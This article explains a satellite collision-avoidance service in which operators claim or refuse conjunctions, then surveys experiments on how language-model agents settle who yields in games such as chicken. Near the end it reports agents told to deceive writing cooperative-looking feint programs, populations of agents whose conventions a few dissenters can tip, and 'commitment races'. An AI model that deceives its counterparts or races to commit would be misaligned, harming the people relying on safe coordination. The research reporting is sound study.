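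Newman and Hejduk write that an operator whose candidate-definitive path passes has a "right" to that path and a duty to follow it until the operator submits another. The right is weak, because a second operator can still file a definitive path through the first one's, and the two then have to settle who moves.

### The board

If a conjunction exceeds either operator's action threshold, the service lists it on a board that both can see. Each operator's stance starts as "none", meaning it has not yet taken a position.

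An operator that changes its stance to "claimed" promises to soon submit a new path that resolves the conjunction without creating another serious one. The other operator should then assume the problem is being handled and try not to change its own path before the time of closest approach. If it does change course and spoils the planned avoidance maneuver, it may have to make one itself. The entry turns gray once the new path passes screening, but it becomes active again if the risk rises, for instance because solar activity has changed the drag on one of the satellites.

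An operator may have good reasons to choose "Refused". The satellite may have no working thruster, the warning may have come after the decision deadline, or the risk may be below that operator's threshold. Some operators might share their satellites' paths as a courtesy but never agree to move. Even a standing refusal is useful, because other operators then know that they are responsible for avoiding the satellite.

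### One conjunction from warning to pass

Suppose operator A's decision deadline is 12 hours before closest approach and operator B's is 4 hours. Both maneuver when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 100,000. A conjunction between them might go like this:

| Hours before closest approach | What happens | A's stance | B's stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A submits a definitive path, and within a minute the service reports a collision probability of 1 in 20,000 | None | None |
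| 29 | A tests three possible burns as candidates, which B cannot see | None | None |
| 26 | B claims the conjunction, so A drops its plans and keeps to its published path | None | Claimed |
| 14 | B discovers a thruster fault before it has submitted a new path, and refuses | None | Refused |
| 13 | A claims and submits two burns as a ranked list; the better one would endanger a third satellite, so the service adopts the other | Claimed | Refused |
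| 10 | A's satellite burns | Claimed | Refused |
| 0 | The satellites pass safely | Claimed | Refused |

B's refusal came two hours before A's deadline to act. If B had found the fault 10 hours before closest approach, that deadline would already have passed. A would have had to refuse as well, leaving neither operator able to resolve the conjunction. B's claim would then have been worse than no claim, because without it A would have moved in time.

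B could have prevented this by submitting its new path before A's deadline, even though B's own deadline was eight hours later. The design specifies only that a claimant will submit a path "shortly".

### Why the designers dropped first come, first served

For some time the designers expected everyone to use the candidate-definitive label. The service would accept only paths free of serious conjunctions, so an operator whose path it rejected would have to find another. Whoever had filed first would have right of way, so nobody would need a board.

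However, accepted paths do not stay free of conjunctions. The service has to record the path of a satellite that cannot steer, wherever it leads, and that path may cross one accepted the day before. Solar storms also change satellites' predicted positions, so after a storm the service could reject an operator's routine update even if it included no burn. Whichever operator happened to update next would have to move.

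An operator could therefore save fuel by updating less often. Suppose a storm has shifted two satellites so that the next update from either one will reveal a conjunction. Satellite A updates every hour and satellite B every eight hours, on unrelated schedules. B will update first only one time in 16, so A makes about 94% of the burns. If B cuts back to one update a day, A makes about 98%. The rule would penalize operators for following SpaceX's recommendation, in Starlink's *API Patterns*, to publish a fresh path every time a satellite contacts the ground.

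A compulsory update schedule would not help much. If both operators had to update hourly, and B always did so ten minutes after A, B would be responsible only for conjunctions that arose in those ten minutes, leaving A with five-sixths of the total. Hejduk and colleagues object that such an accident of timing has nothing to do with which satellite could move more easily.

That objection alone would not be decisive, because a catalog number is just as arbitrary. But unlike a catalog number, the timing of an update is up to the operator, who could easily delay it to save fuel even though everyone's safety depends on it.

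### Why they rejected central assignment

The service could instead have chosen which satellite should move. To choose well, it would need details of each fleet that operators may regard as trade secrets, and the operators would have to accept its decisions. Hejduk and colleagues thought this would be very difficult to arrange even within the United States or Europe, and unrealistic worldwide. Newman and Hejduk point out that Europe, Australia, Japan and India are building their own traffic centers, probably with their own rules, and that Russia and China are even less likely to accept common rules.

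Private agreements were another obstacle. SpaceX and OneWeb have agreed on their own methods for OneWeb satellites that climb or descend through Starlink. When many satellites are climbing at once, two operators might meet daily to divide up the burns. A central service would have to reprogram its rules after each of these agreements, and it still could not make a satellite move if the operator refused.

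This is a convincing case against a service that tries to find the best answer to every conjunction, but a less convincing one against a simple default that operators can override. For example, a rule that the satellite with the higher catalog number moves unless the operators agree otherwise requires no private data and no knowledge of what the operators have agreed. Newman and Hejduk say that fleets have negotiated variations even on the relatively uncontroversial rule that a passing satellite yields to one on station, but a default allows such variations.

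The board would work with a default right-of-way rule, because an operator can claim a conjunction for any reason, including a general rule or a private deal. It records which operator will move but doesn't determine which one should. Hejduk and colleagues expect licensing authorities to write guidance on sharing the burden fairly, so they have mostly postponed the right-of-way question.

### Where voluntary claims could fail

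The best argument for voluntary claims is that they work well when an operator is out of contact. If a central authority ordered a satellite to move while its ground station was down, the other operator might assume that the order had gone through. On the board, an operator has to act to make a claim, so one that is out of contact stays at "none". In the Aeolus case, ESA would have seen that SpaceX had promised nothing, whether or not anyone at SpaceX was reading messages.

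The protection is much weaker once an operator has made a claim. If B claims a conjunction and then loses its ground station, its stance stays "claimed". Hejduk and colleagues say that changing the stance to "refused" would often let the other side take over, but an operator with a failed system may be unable to change it, and they do not explain who else could. A simple remedy would be a time limit, so that a claim lapses if the operator has not submitted a new path by, for example, an hour before the other side's deadline.

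The design also has no next step if both operators refuse. Some double refusals would be unavoidable, as when one satellite has no thruster and the other operator has run out of time. But two operators that could both move might also refuse, each hoping the other would give in. A refusal is easy to post and visible to the other side, so it is a convenient way to commit to holding course. The commitment is not very strong, because the operator can change its stance later. Both operators would at least see the deadlock while they still had time to talk.

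Hejduk and colleagues discuss the problem of waiting. If one operator must commit 24 hours before closest approach and the other only 12 hours before, the second could avoid ever moving by leaving its stance at "none". The board may even make this easier, because the first operator can see that it has no promise to rely on, and by the earlier reasoning it will usually have to move. Hejduk and colleagues say that no system can avoid such problems, and they leave them to regulators. SpaceX's agreements with the operators of passing satellites make good use of the same difference in deadlines.

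An audit might discourage operators from waiting for others to move. Newman and Hejduk planned to let anyone view the record of how operators had handled each serious conjunction, so that regulators could check their licensees and other operators could complain. But Hejduk and colleagues say that auditors need not care who moved, as long as someone did and the operators involved were satisfied. An operator that waited out every conjunction could pass the audit if the other operators always moved in time and never complained. If an operator appeared in 1,000 entries and had claimed only 20 of them, the imbalance would be obvious, but a regulator would need some standard of a fair share before it could object.

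### What flew

The partners planned a nine-month trial starting in January 2024. The software would respond to conjunctions well below the usual thresholds so that there would be enough to learn from. People would monitor the system, could shut it off, and would handle any truly dangerous conjunction by hand. If Starling met too few Starlinks, its controllers would carefully lower it into the Starlink fleet.

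One of the four satellites, nicknamed "Blinky", needed rebooting so often that the start slipped by about five months. The revised plan ran from May 20 to December 31, 2024, with the first couple of months set aside for checking software. After the mission's first phase, Benz reported in *Starling CubeSat Swarm* that timing inconsistencies had prevented the satellites from maneuvering autonomously.

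The team evidently overcame this. According to NASA, Starling used the screening service to accept responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then autonomously planned and executed a maneuver that resolved it. This reversed the roles in the standing agreement, under which Starlink satellites move for NASA's. SpaceNews' *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms* places the tests in early 2025, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA and SpaceX work to improve coordination of space traffic* (2025) had relayed NASA's account by March 28. Roger Hunter, who manages the NASA program that funds Starling, called it "the first demonstration of a collaborative space traffic management system".

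NASA has published little else about the result. It describes a single maneuver, while SpaceNews refers to "maneuvers" without giving a number. The plan included three measures of success: screening in under a minute, detecting nearly all serious conjunctions on board, and planning a response to nearly all of them. NASA's public accounts give no figures for any of the three. Hejduk and colleagues intended to document the results fully in conference papers and journal articles, but these do not seem to have appeared. The mission continued, and a later NASA article about it covers communication between satellites and the tracking of nearby objects but mentions no further encounters with Starlink.

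It is also unclear how real the close approach was. On a mission page revised in March 2026, NASA says that Starling resolved a "conjunction simulation test" with a Starlink satellite. The satellites may have passed each other at a harmless distance that the software treated as dangerous, which would fit the plan to use lower thresholds. Or the team may have given the software an invented conjunction. In either case, the satellite actually maneuvered, but probably nothing was at risk.

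One success is very weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of passing a single trial. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 claims fail, the partners would need about 300 successes in a row, or slightly more than one a day for the planned nine months.

The result is better evidence that the parts work together. An operator could submit a path to a service run by another operator, get an answer in time, accept responsibility and have its satellite plan the burn, without the two sides negotiating by telephone. Problems with file formats, clocks or many other details could have disrupted this process, and engineers cannot rule out such faults by analysis alone.

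The test did not involve the conflict of interest that makes right of way difficult. NASA and SpaceX had designed the procedure together and already had an agreement about who moves. More importantly, NASA wanted Starling to maneuver, which operators normally prefer to avoid, because that was the purpose of the experiment. Rival companies would each prefer the other to claim responsibility for maneuvering, and a test between willing partners cannot show whether either of them would.

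Willing partners could still test these failures safely. In some trials, Starling's team could claim a harmless conjunction and then go silent without warning SpaceX's controllers, to see whether the Starlink satellite takes over before its deadline. In others, both sides could refuse. NASA has not reported any such trials.

### What became of the service

SpaceX kept the screening service running after the experiment, as Newman and Hejduk had expected. By early 2026, SpaceX had more than a dozen operators in a closed trial. In August it opened Stargaze, its tracking system based on Starlink's star cameras, to outside operators through the same platform, according to *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (donmcgee, 2026). Satcat, the coordination service that follows the Space Safety Coalition's practices, can also use SpaceX's system to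 screen its users' paths.

Claiming responsibility for a maneuver has worked less well. According to Starlink's *Claim maneuver responsibility for a conjunction event*, SpaceX disables this function by default "to avoid miscommunication", and operators have to ask for it. The service rejects a second claim on the same conjunction, which is a sensible way to stop both satellites from moving. But an operator can override the rejection with a "force" option, and then both claims stand.

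Starlink's *Conjunction Events*, SpaceX's current description of the board's entries, does not mention claims. Starlink's *Quick-Start Guide* recommends that operators list an email address and a phone number so that others can contact them about conjunctions. Some pairs of operators may have asked SpaceX to switch claims on. For everyone else, screening is now fast and automatic, but operators are again deciding who moves by email and telephone.

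SpaceX does not say what miscommunication it was worried about. It may have worried that one operator would not watch the board, which is useful only if both do. If B never looks at it, A cannot tell whether "none" means that B is undecided or that B does not know about the conjunction, and A's own claim will not stop B from moving.

The platform also has no equivalent of the candidate-definitive label. Starlink's *Trajectories* lists only two types of submission: definitive paths, which all users can see, and hypothetical ones, which only the submitting operator can see. This allows a failure that the 2023 design could have prevented. Suppose two satellites on crossing orbits are on course to collide, and each operator tests a forward burn as a hypothetical path. Both tests pass because the service compares each burn with the other satellite's old path. Both operators then file their burns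 as definitive, which puts the satellites back on course to collide.

With candidate-definitive paths, the service would have checked and adopted the first burn in a single step. The second operator's burn would then have failed the check against the first satellite's new path, so only one satellite would have moved. First come, first served works well when two operators are both trying to dodge, though it is a poor general rule.

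The current service should normally catch the mistake within a minute or two, leaving the operators time to try again. Starlink's *Architecture and Internals* explains that the service takes new paths from a queue in batches and compares them with those already on record, but SpaceX does not say whether it also compares paths within a batch. If it does not, a conflict between two burns filed at nearly the same moment could go unnoticed until one operator next updated its path.

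Stargaze could fill one of the gaps in the board by showing whether an operator that had claimed a conjunction had actually made its burn. It makes about 30 million sightings a day, and in the late-2025 close approach it quickly detected another satellite's unannounced maneuver. But it cannot reveal a burn that an operator is still planning, and SpaceX acknowledges that it does not track every object in the public radar catalogs.

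Since spring 2026, according to Starlink's *CDMs*, an operator can receive two warnings for one conjunction, one based on the path the other operator submitted and one based on Stargaze's observations. The warnings could differ widely if the other satellite has a burn planned, and the operators would need to agree on which one to use before deciding whether either satellite has to move.

### A shared service run by one competitor

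NASA had planned to build the ground service itself, and its Ames Research Center began adapting Freddie, its system for keeping drones apart, to handle satellites. But SpaceX built the service used in the test, and NASA notes that SpaceX manages both Starlink and the collision avoidance ground system. The largest operator in low orbit therefore runs the service that warns its rivals about conjunctions with its own satellites.

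Starlink accounts for about two thirds of active satellites, so a service that includes its planned paths is useful even if few other operators join. SpaceX has the money to run the service for free and a strong interest in knowing where other satellites are going. According to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX unveils space traffic management system*, operators must supply their ephemerides to take part, which gives them a reason to share data that many have withheld. This condition will not persuade operators who avoid SpaceX for political reasons.

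Rivals also have to trust SpaceX with their hypothetical paths. Other users cannot see these, but they are stored on servers that SpaceX runs, so a company testing burns might reveal to SpaceX where it plans to move its fleet. Users receive warnings based on Stargaze but are not allowed to inspect the paths behind them, so if SpaceX accused a rival of an unannounced maneuver, the rival could not check the evidence on the platform. SpaceX also sets the terms of service and can change how the system works, as it did when it restricted claims.

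Newman and Hejduk had imagined a single service, perhaps in a neutral country, with records that anyone could inspect. Only satellite operators can currently access SpaceX's system through software, so a researcher or journalist would find it hard to carry out the kind of audit Newman and Hejduk described. The US government has made some checks of its own. The Office of Space Commerce committed to evaluating SpaceX's software, according to its *NOAA, SpaceX Enter Cooperative Agreement for Automated Collision Avoidance R&D*. Such an evaluation can show whether the calculations are right, but not whether SpaceX will always treat its competitors fairly.

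Operators no longer need SpaceX just to get quick screening. The government's system, TraCSS, can return results in two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. That is slower than SpaceX's service but fast enough for a satellite that fires its thrusters five hours after settling a plan. Operators can send the same ephemeris to both systems and rely on one if the other fails or its owner behaves badly.

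Competing services can each do their own screening, but they would have to exchange claims almost instantly and agree on which came first. Otherwise, if A claims a conjunction on SpaceX's service and B watches only TraCSS, B will not know that A has promised to move, and both satellites may dodge.

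## Experiments on conventions and commitment among AI agents

The Starling test left out conflicts in which each agent prefers to hold course. Researchers can create such conflicts in the laboratory, where they control each agent's goals and information. In most of the recent experiments, language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) play simple games with fixed payoffs.

The games closest to a right-of-way problem are chicken and battle of the sexes. Chicken has the same structure as the satellite game. Each player can hold firm or yield, and both do worst if neither yields. In battle of the sexes, two players prefer different activities but earn something only if they choose the same one, so one of them has to give way.

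*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Conflict, defined broadly, is any outcome between agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one without being worse for another. Two agents that each want the other to yield have different goals, so strictly their failures count as conflict, even if both yield at once. But the paper also treats two self-driving cars on the same road as having nearly identical goals, because a crash would hurt both far more than gaining a few seconds would help either.

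Whether a failure counts as miscoordination or conflict affects what to expect from better AI. Researchers who draw this distinction think miscoordination will probably fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, while conflict may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its own interests.

### Agents trained apart

Researchers ran into this problem before they had capable language models. Game-playing programs are often trained by self-play, in which a program practices with copies of itself. Suppose two players must each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Copies that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. But two programs from separate training runs have probably settled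 on different levers. They match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11.

Hu and colleagues used this example in 2020 to introduce a training method called Other-Play. The tenth lever is the best choice when playing with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out. Other-Play teaches programs to choose it by shuffling the labels of interchangeable options during training, so that partners cannot rely on a convention only they share. This works when the game contains something distinctive, but if the only question is which of two identical agents yields, neither option stands out.

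Hammond and colleagues produced a similar failure with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Another model described each traffic scene, and the two trained copies chose what to do. The trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the researchers built in the incompatibility, the failure rate does not show how often real products would clash. But each convention worked among drivers who shared it, so testing either model only with its own copies would have missed the problem.

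### When two copies of one model meet

Two copies of the same model can predict each other by consulting themselves. In some games, this gives them a reason to cooperate, because each expects the other to choose as it does. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality. The same reasoning does not help when exactly one agent must yield, because each copy can foresee only that both will yield or both will hold firm.

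Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-round games. The models could not communicate, and each was told that its partner was the same model. They received a table of payoffs and gave a probability for each action. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination. They scored the pair's joint payoff on a scale where −1 is the worst possible result, 0 is the pair's payoff in the poorest symmetric Nash equilibrium, and +1 is the best possible result.

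Eleven of the models were fairly small and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Their hardest game was pure anti-coordination, in which three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5. In a simple version with two actions, the pair wins a point if their choices differ and loses one if they match. Two coin tosses would win half the time and score 0, while a score of −0.5 means winning only a quarter of the time. The Gemma models did worse than chance because copies of the same model reasoned similarly and so often chose the same action.

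The two commercial models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, and a score of 0.86 in the simple version means choosing differently about 93% of the time. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of any signal or player number that could break the tie. That can't be the whole explanation, because two copies that had identical information and chose independently could not be expected to differ more than half the time in the simple version. Something must have distinguished GPT's copies. The researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so if the prompts included those numbers, the stronger models may have used them to break the tie while the weaker ones ignored them.

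Chicken is a less reliable test of whether agents can settle who yields. Gemma 3 12B, one of the models that failed badly at anti-coordination, scored 0.76 in chicken. Two copies that both yield probably do quite well in chicken because they avoid the crash, whereas in anti-coordination they fail if they choose alike. A good score in chicken may therefore reflect caution rather than an ability to settle who yields.

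The same difficulty affects *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios, such as defense ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Models playing against themselves reached a socially best outcome in an average of 77% of the chicken scenarios, with results from 36% for Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus. But mutual yielding counts as a success in chicken. In battle of the sexes, where one side has to give up its preferred outcome for the pair to succeed, the average was 47%.

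That is slightly worse than tossing coins. If each copy knows only which option it prefers, and insists on it with some fixed probability, the pair can match at most half the time. Copies of GPT-5 Nano matched 23% of the time, the rate expected if each copy insisted, or each gave way, 87% of the time. Copies of Claude 4.5 Opus matched 68% of the time, so they must have found clues in the stories that led both to the same answer. A scenario about technical standards might make one standard look safer, for example, whichever side a copy was on. Real disputes often contain such clues too, but Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write and filter the scenarios, and the clues a language model puts into a story may be unusually easy for other language models to find.

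Games between groups of agents are harder than games between pairs. When Sinishaw and colleagues tested the open-weight models in games with four to six agents and three possible actions, almost all scores fell below the equilibrium benchmark. The researchers left the two commercial models out of these games because of the cost.

### Partners from different developers

Agents that meet in practice will often come from different developers. This could make it easier to settle who yields, since different models are less likely to make the same choice at the same moment. They may also have different habits.

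Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired four open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba in every combination, for 50 rounds of each game. In battle of the sexes, Player A got a higher payoff if both chose the opera, and Player B if both chose football. Each player saw its own payoffs. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, the pairs that coordinated chose the opera in nearly every round, so the higher payoff went to whichever model was Player A. Like other arbitrary conventions, this one prevented coordination failures but favored one side.

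However, the models may have chosen opera because it was listed first, rather than to defer to Player A. Choosing the first option would no longer coordinate the agents if two developers listed the options in different orders.

The convention also weakened when some models reasoned step by step. Player B began to push for football, and the pairs matched less often. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure how far each pair's overall choices lie from the nearest equilibrium. For two copies of Llama-3-8B, this distance grew from 0.03 to 0.39, which fits Hammond's worry that ability can sharpen a conflict. For two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, however, it shrank from 0.30 to 0.03. The measure can also miss failures, because two players may choose each option about as often as an equilibrium requires but choose it in different rounds.

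Wording can matter as much as payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, three of these models always cooperated when they answered directly. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels, the models no longer always cooperated. An agent's cooperation in a familiar game is therefore weak evidence of how it would act if the same choice were described differently.

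Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, and had 16 of the models play one another. Coordination scores varied less across models (62% to 85%) than cooperation did (1.5% to 71.5%). The coordination score covers several games, including battle of the sexes and matching pennies (in which one player wins only if the other loses), so it does not separately measure who gives way.

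In Affonso's results for risky choices, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking that includes two versions of chicken. If two models each held firm 9% of the time in chicken, they would crash in fewer than 1% of games, but both would yield in about 83%, and exactly one would yield in only 16%.

Differences between versions of one company's models may be a bigger problem for conventions. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and its later GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, while Google's models became more cooperative from one generation to the next. What an agent has learned to expect from a partner could be wrong after the partner's developer updates it.

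Mixing models did less harm in a test with longer tasks. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of three models took the roles of warrior, forager and miner. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination than the same models did when each worked with copies of itself, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The mixed teams mostly did better on tasks that needed no coordination, and five of the six had overall scores within 0.8 points of that baseline.

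*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points when playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3 with its own copies. Teams with one Grok and one or more copies of o4-mini scored in between. Earlier programs that learned Hanabi by self-play did far worse with unfamiliar partners than with their own copies. Language models may avoid that drop because they all learn from human writing and so start with many of the same conventions, but a comparison of two models can't establish this.

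Which agent speaks first can affect the outcome. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) had pairs of models solve a maze together. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 Mini did. The second speaker tended to copy the first one's way of describing the maze, even when its own was better. Both models seem to defer to the first speaker without having agreed to, a simple convention that worked badly when the weaker model went first.

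Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same goals can coordinate if one announces what it will do and the rest follow, because none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. If the agents have different goals, the first speaker can claim the better role, and two agents may speak at once. Communication also fails if an agent does not realize there is anything to discuss, or if two agents take the same words to mean different actions. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents may need agreed protocols for safety-critical uses, which people could write or the agents could invent.

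Having to communicate can itself lower performance, even when the agents are copies of the same model. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared one model that held two partial descriptions of a problem with two copies that held one description each. For all 11 models, working with a partner accounted for 80% to 86% of the total loss in performance, and combining the descriptions accounted for the rest. Changing the instructions recovered a substantial part of the loss, so these models could work together better than they did by default.

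### Taking turns

When two agents meet repeatedly, they can share the burden by alternating. People often do this in the game battle of the sexes. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested whether language models would too. If both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7. If they chose differently, neither got any. Each pair played ten rounds and could see the history.

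Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play with a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose the option with the higher payoff for itself every time, so the players' choices matched in only half the rounds. Changing the labels, payoffs or cover story made no difference. When asked to predict its partner's next move, however, GPT-4 was right from the fifth round onward. When it watched the same game between two other players, it predicted correctly from the third round onward.

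The researchers then told GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. It began to take turns from the fifth round. It also matched more often with other language models:

| Partner | Rounds matched by GPT-4 | Rounds matched by GPT-4 when it predicts first |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating program | 50% | 80% |
| Claude 2 | 50% | 80% |
| text-davinci-003 | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-4 without the instruction | 60% | 90% |

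The instruction also helped human partners. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played with the predicting version coordinated more often and earned about 0.7 points more per round in battle of the sexes.

But the model that adapts can end up yielding most of the time. When the predicting GPT-4 took the first seat against an ordinary copy, they chose the same option in nine rounds out of ten, always the one worth more points to the ordinary copy. The reported rates imply that the ordinary copy earned 90 points and the predicting one 63, while two ordinary copies playing each other earned 60 and 42. Prediction therefore raised both scores, but it raised the ordinary copy's score more.

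Taking turns works only if the agents also agree on whose turn comes first. Akata and colleagues' alternating program always began with the option its partner preferred. When two copies of it played each other, both gave way at the same time, so they never matched in ten rounds.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and later ones vary in how well they coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of repeated battle-of-the-sexes games, and GPT-4o did moderately well. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model for its time, remained mostly uncoordinated.

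### How a population settles on a convention

A convention between two agents is less useful if each has to develop a new one with every partner. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied whether a population could develop a shared convention without a leader. They used groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. In each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters as a name. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five encounters but did not know that they belonged to a group.

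Every population agreed on a single name. With three of the four models, they did so within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. The researchers randomized the order of the letters, so the agents could not have agreed by picking the first one.

When Llama-3.1-70B agents had only two names to choose from, Q and M, they kept a name after 99.4% of successes and switched after 97.3% of failures. If two agents always met each other and began with different names, both would usually switch, so at first they would fail to match again about 95% of the time. By the third encounter, though, the model leaned toward M, and with the reported probabilities this small shared preference would raise the pair's chance of matching to about 53%. Random pairing also helped in the experiment, because an agent that switched then met a different agent.

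The agents did not start with that preference. With no memory, they chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third interaction they chose it 56.3% of the time, and the preference grew stronger over the group's later encounters. A developer who tested one agent alone would have found no bias and failed to predict which convention the population would adopt.

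Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other name. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The 2% figure comes from a population of 48 Llama-3-70B agents, so a single agent was enough. The 67% figure, a majority, comes from Llama-2-70B. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned their weaker convention without any outside pressure. An attacker could therefore find some conventions very easy to change, while a designer might find a bad one almost impossible to fix.

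Critics objected that the models might have been repeating what they had learned from published accounts of such games, and that reusing a name that had just worked was trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the setup as a standard one for studying conventions in people and machines. It also cites the collective bias and the tipping points, which are harder to explain as repetition of published accounts. Its argument about the bias is convincing, because a textbook version of the game gives every name an equal chance.

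The experiment has two other important limits as evidence about who yields. All agents in a population ran the same model, and they had to agree on the same letter but had no stake in which one it was. When two agents must settle right of way, one has to yield while the other holds firm. Choosing the same action would be a failure, so they would need a convention that assigned them different roles.

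### Programs that read each other

Software agents can settle roles by showing each other exactly how they will decide, which human bargainers can't do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*).

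The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who changed earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

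Identical programs with identical inputs do identical things, so the agents also need an input that differs between them to decide who yields. Suppose each agent has a different number, an agent that yields loses 1, and if both hold firm, each loses 10. Both developers could submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, the agent with the lower number yields. Otherwise, hold firm." Exactly one agent then yields. The lower-numbered agent's developer would prefer that the other agent yield, but can't achieve this by submitting a different program. The opponent would then hold firm, and the best reply would still be to yield and lose 1.

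This solution fails if two developers write the same rule in slightly different words. Neither program then recognizes the other, so both hold firm and each loses 10. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests comparing the programs' behavior instead of their text. Because no general method can decide whether any two programs behave alike, it uses language models to interpret the programs approximately.

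Letting agents read each other's code also does not determine which convention their developers should choose. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any pure Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game is still an equilibrium when the players submit programs, because each player can submit one that ignores the other and always plays its part. In chicken, "A always yields and B always holds firm" is therefore a program equilibrium, and so is the reverse.

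Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models read such code. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they also scrambled the other names in the code. Models made more mistakes with strategies that acted at random.

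In a further experiment, agents running Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game with similar incentives. Over ten rounds, they saw their opponents' previous code and revised their own. Agents instructed to deceive wrote programs with feints that looked cooperative, but they did not earn much more than their opponents, perhaps because the opponents could read the code and respond. The experiment used only these two games and one model, so the results do not show whether agents from rival developers could agree on who yields.

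In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), agents write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. The model can recognize that two strategies have similar conditions for cooperating even if the wording differs, which would fix the fragility of comparing texts word for word. But the agents then have to trust the model's interpretation. If it misreads about one strategy in eight, as o4-mini did with code, two agents that both promise to hold firm "unless the other agent has the same rule" could sometimes crash.

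### The race to commit first

Readable programs also make it easier to claim the better role by committing first, but both sides may then commit to holding firm. An agent that makes the best reply to whatever it reads will yield to a program that always holds firm, so each developer has a reason to publish such a program first. AI safety researchers call this a commitment race. The danger is greater if agents commit before thinking carefully, which they may do because thinking takes time and learning what the other side has done may only weaken their position.

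Games between copies of GPT-4 show, on a small scale, the incentive not to adapt, since the copy that never adapted earned more than the copy that predicted it. A 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament hints at the same incentive. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, programs in the tournament could read each other's code, but analyzing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Ignoring an opponent's code risks only a poor score in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken, two programs that ignored each other and held firm would crash every time.

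None of these experiments let agents choose when to commit in a game of chicken, so they are indirect evidence and do not show how often language models would race to commit first. A model that almost always avoids risky choices, as most of the models Affonso tested did, might not race unless its owner told it to.

One reply is that agents need not reward a hasty commitment. The example program could be changed so that, when it doesn't recognize the other program, it usually yields but holds firm with a small probability r. An opponent that always holds firm would then lose 10r on average. If r is above 10%, that is more than the 1 it would lose by yielding. With r at 12%, the opponent would lose 1.2 on average, so it has no reason to defy the rule. If two honest developers' programs fail to recognize each other, they crash in about 1.4% of encounters rather than all of them.

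The threat works only if the opponent reads it correctly and cares about the loss. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's finding that models struggle with random strategies is a bad sign here. The threat also has to exist before the opponent commits. An opponent that has already committed can't respond to it, so carrying it out would harm both agents for nothing.

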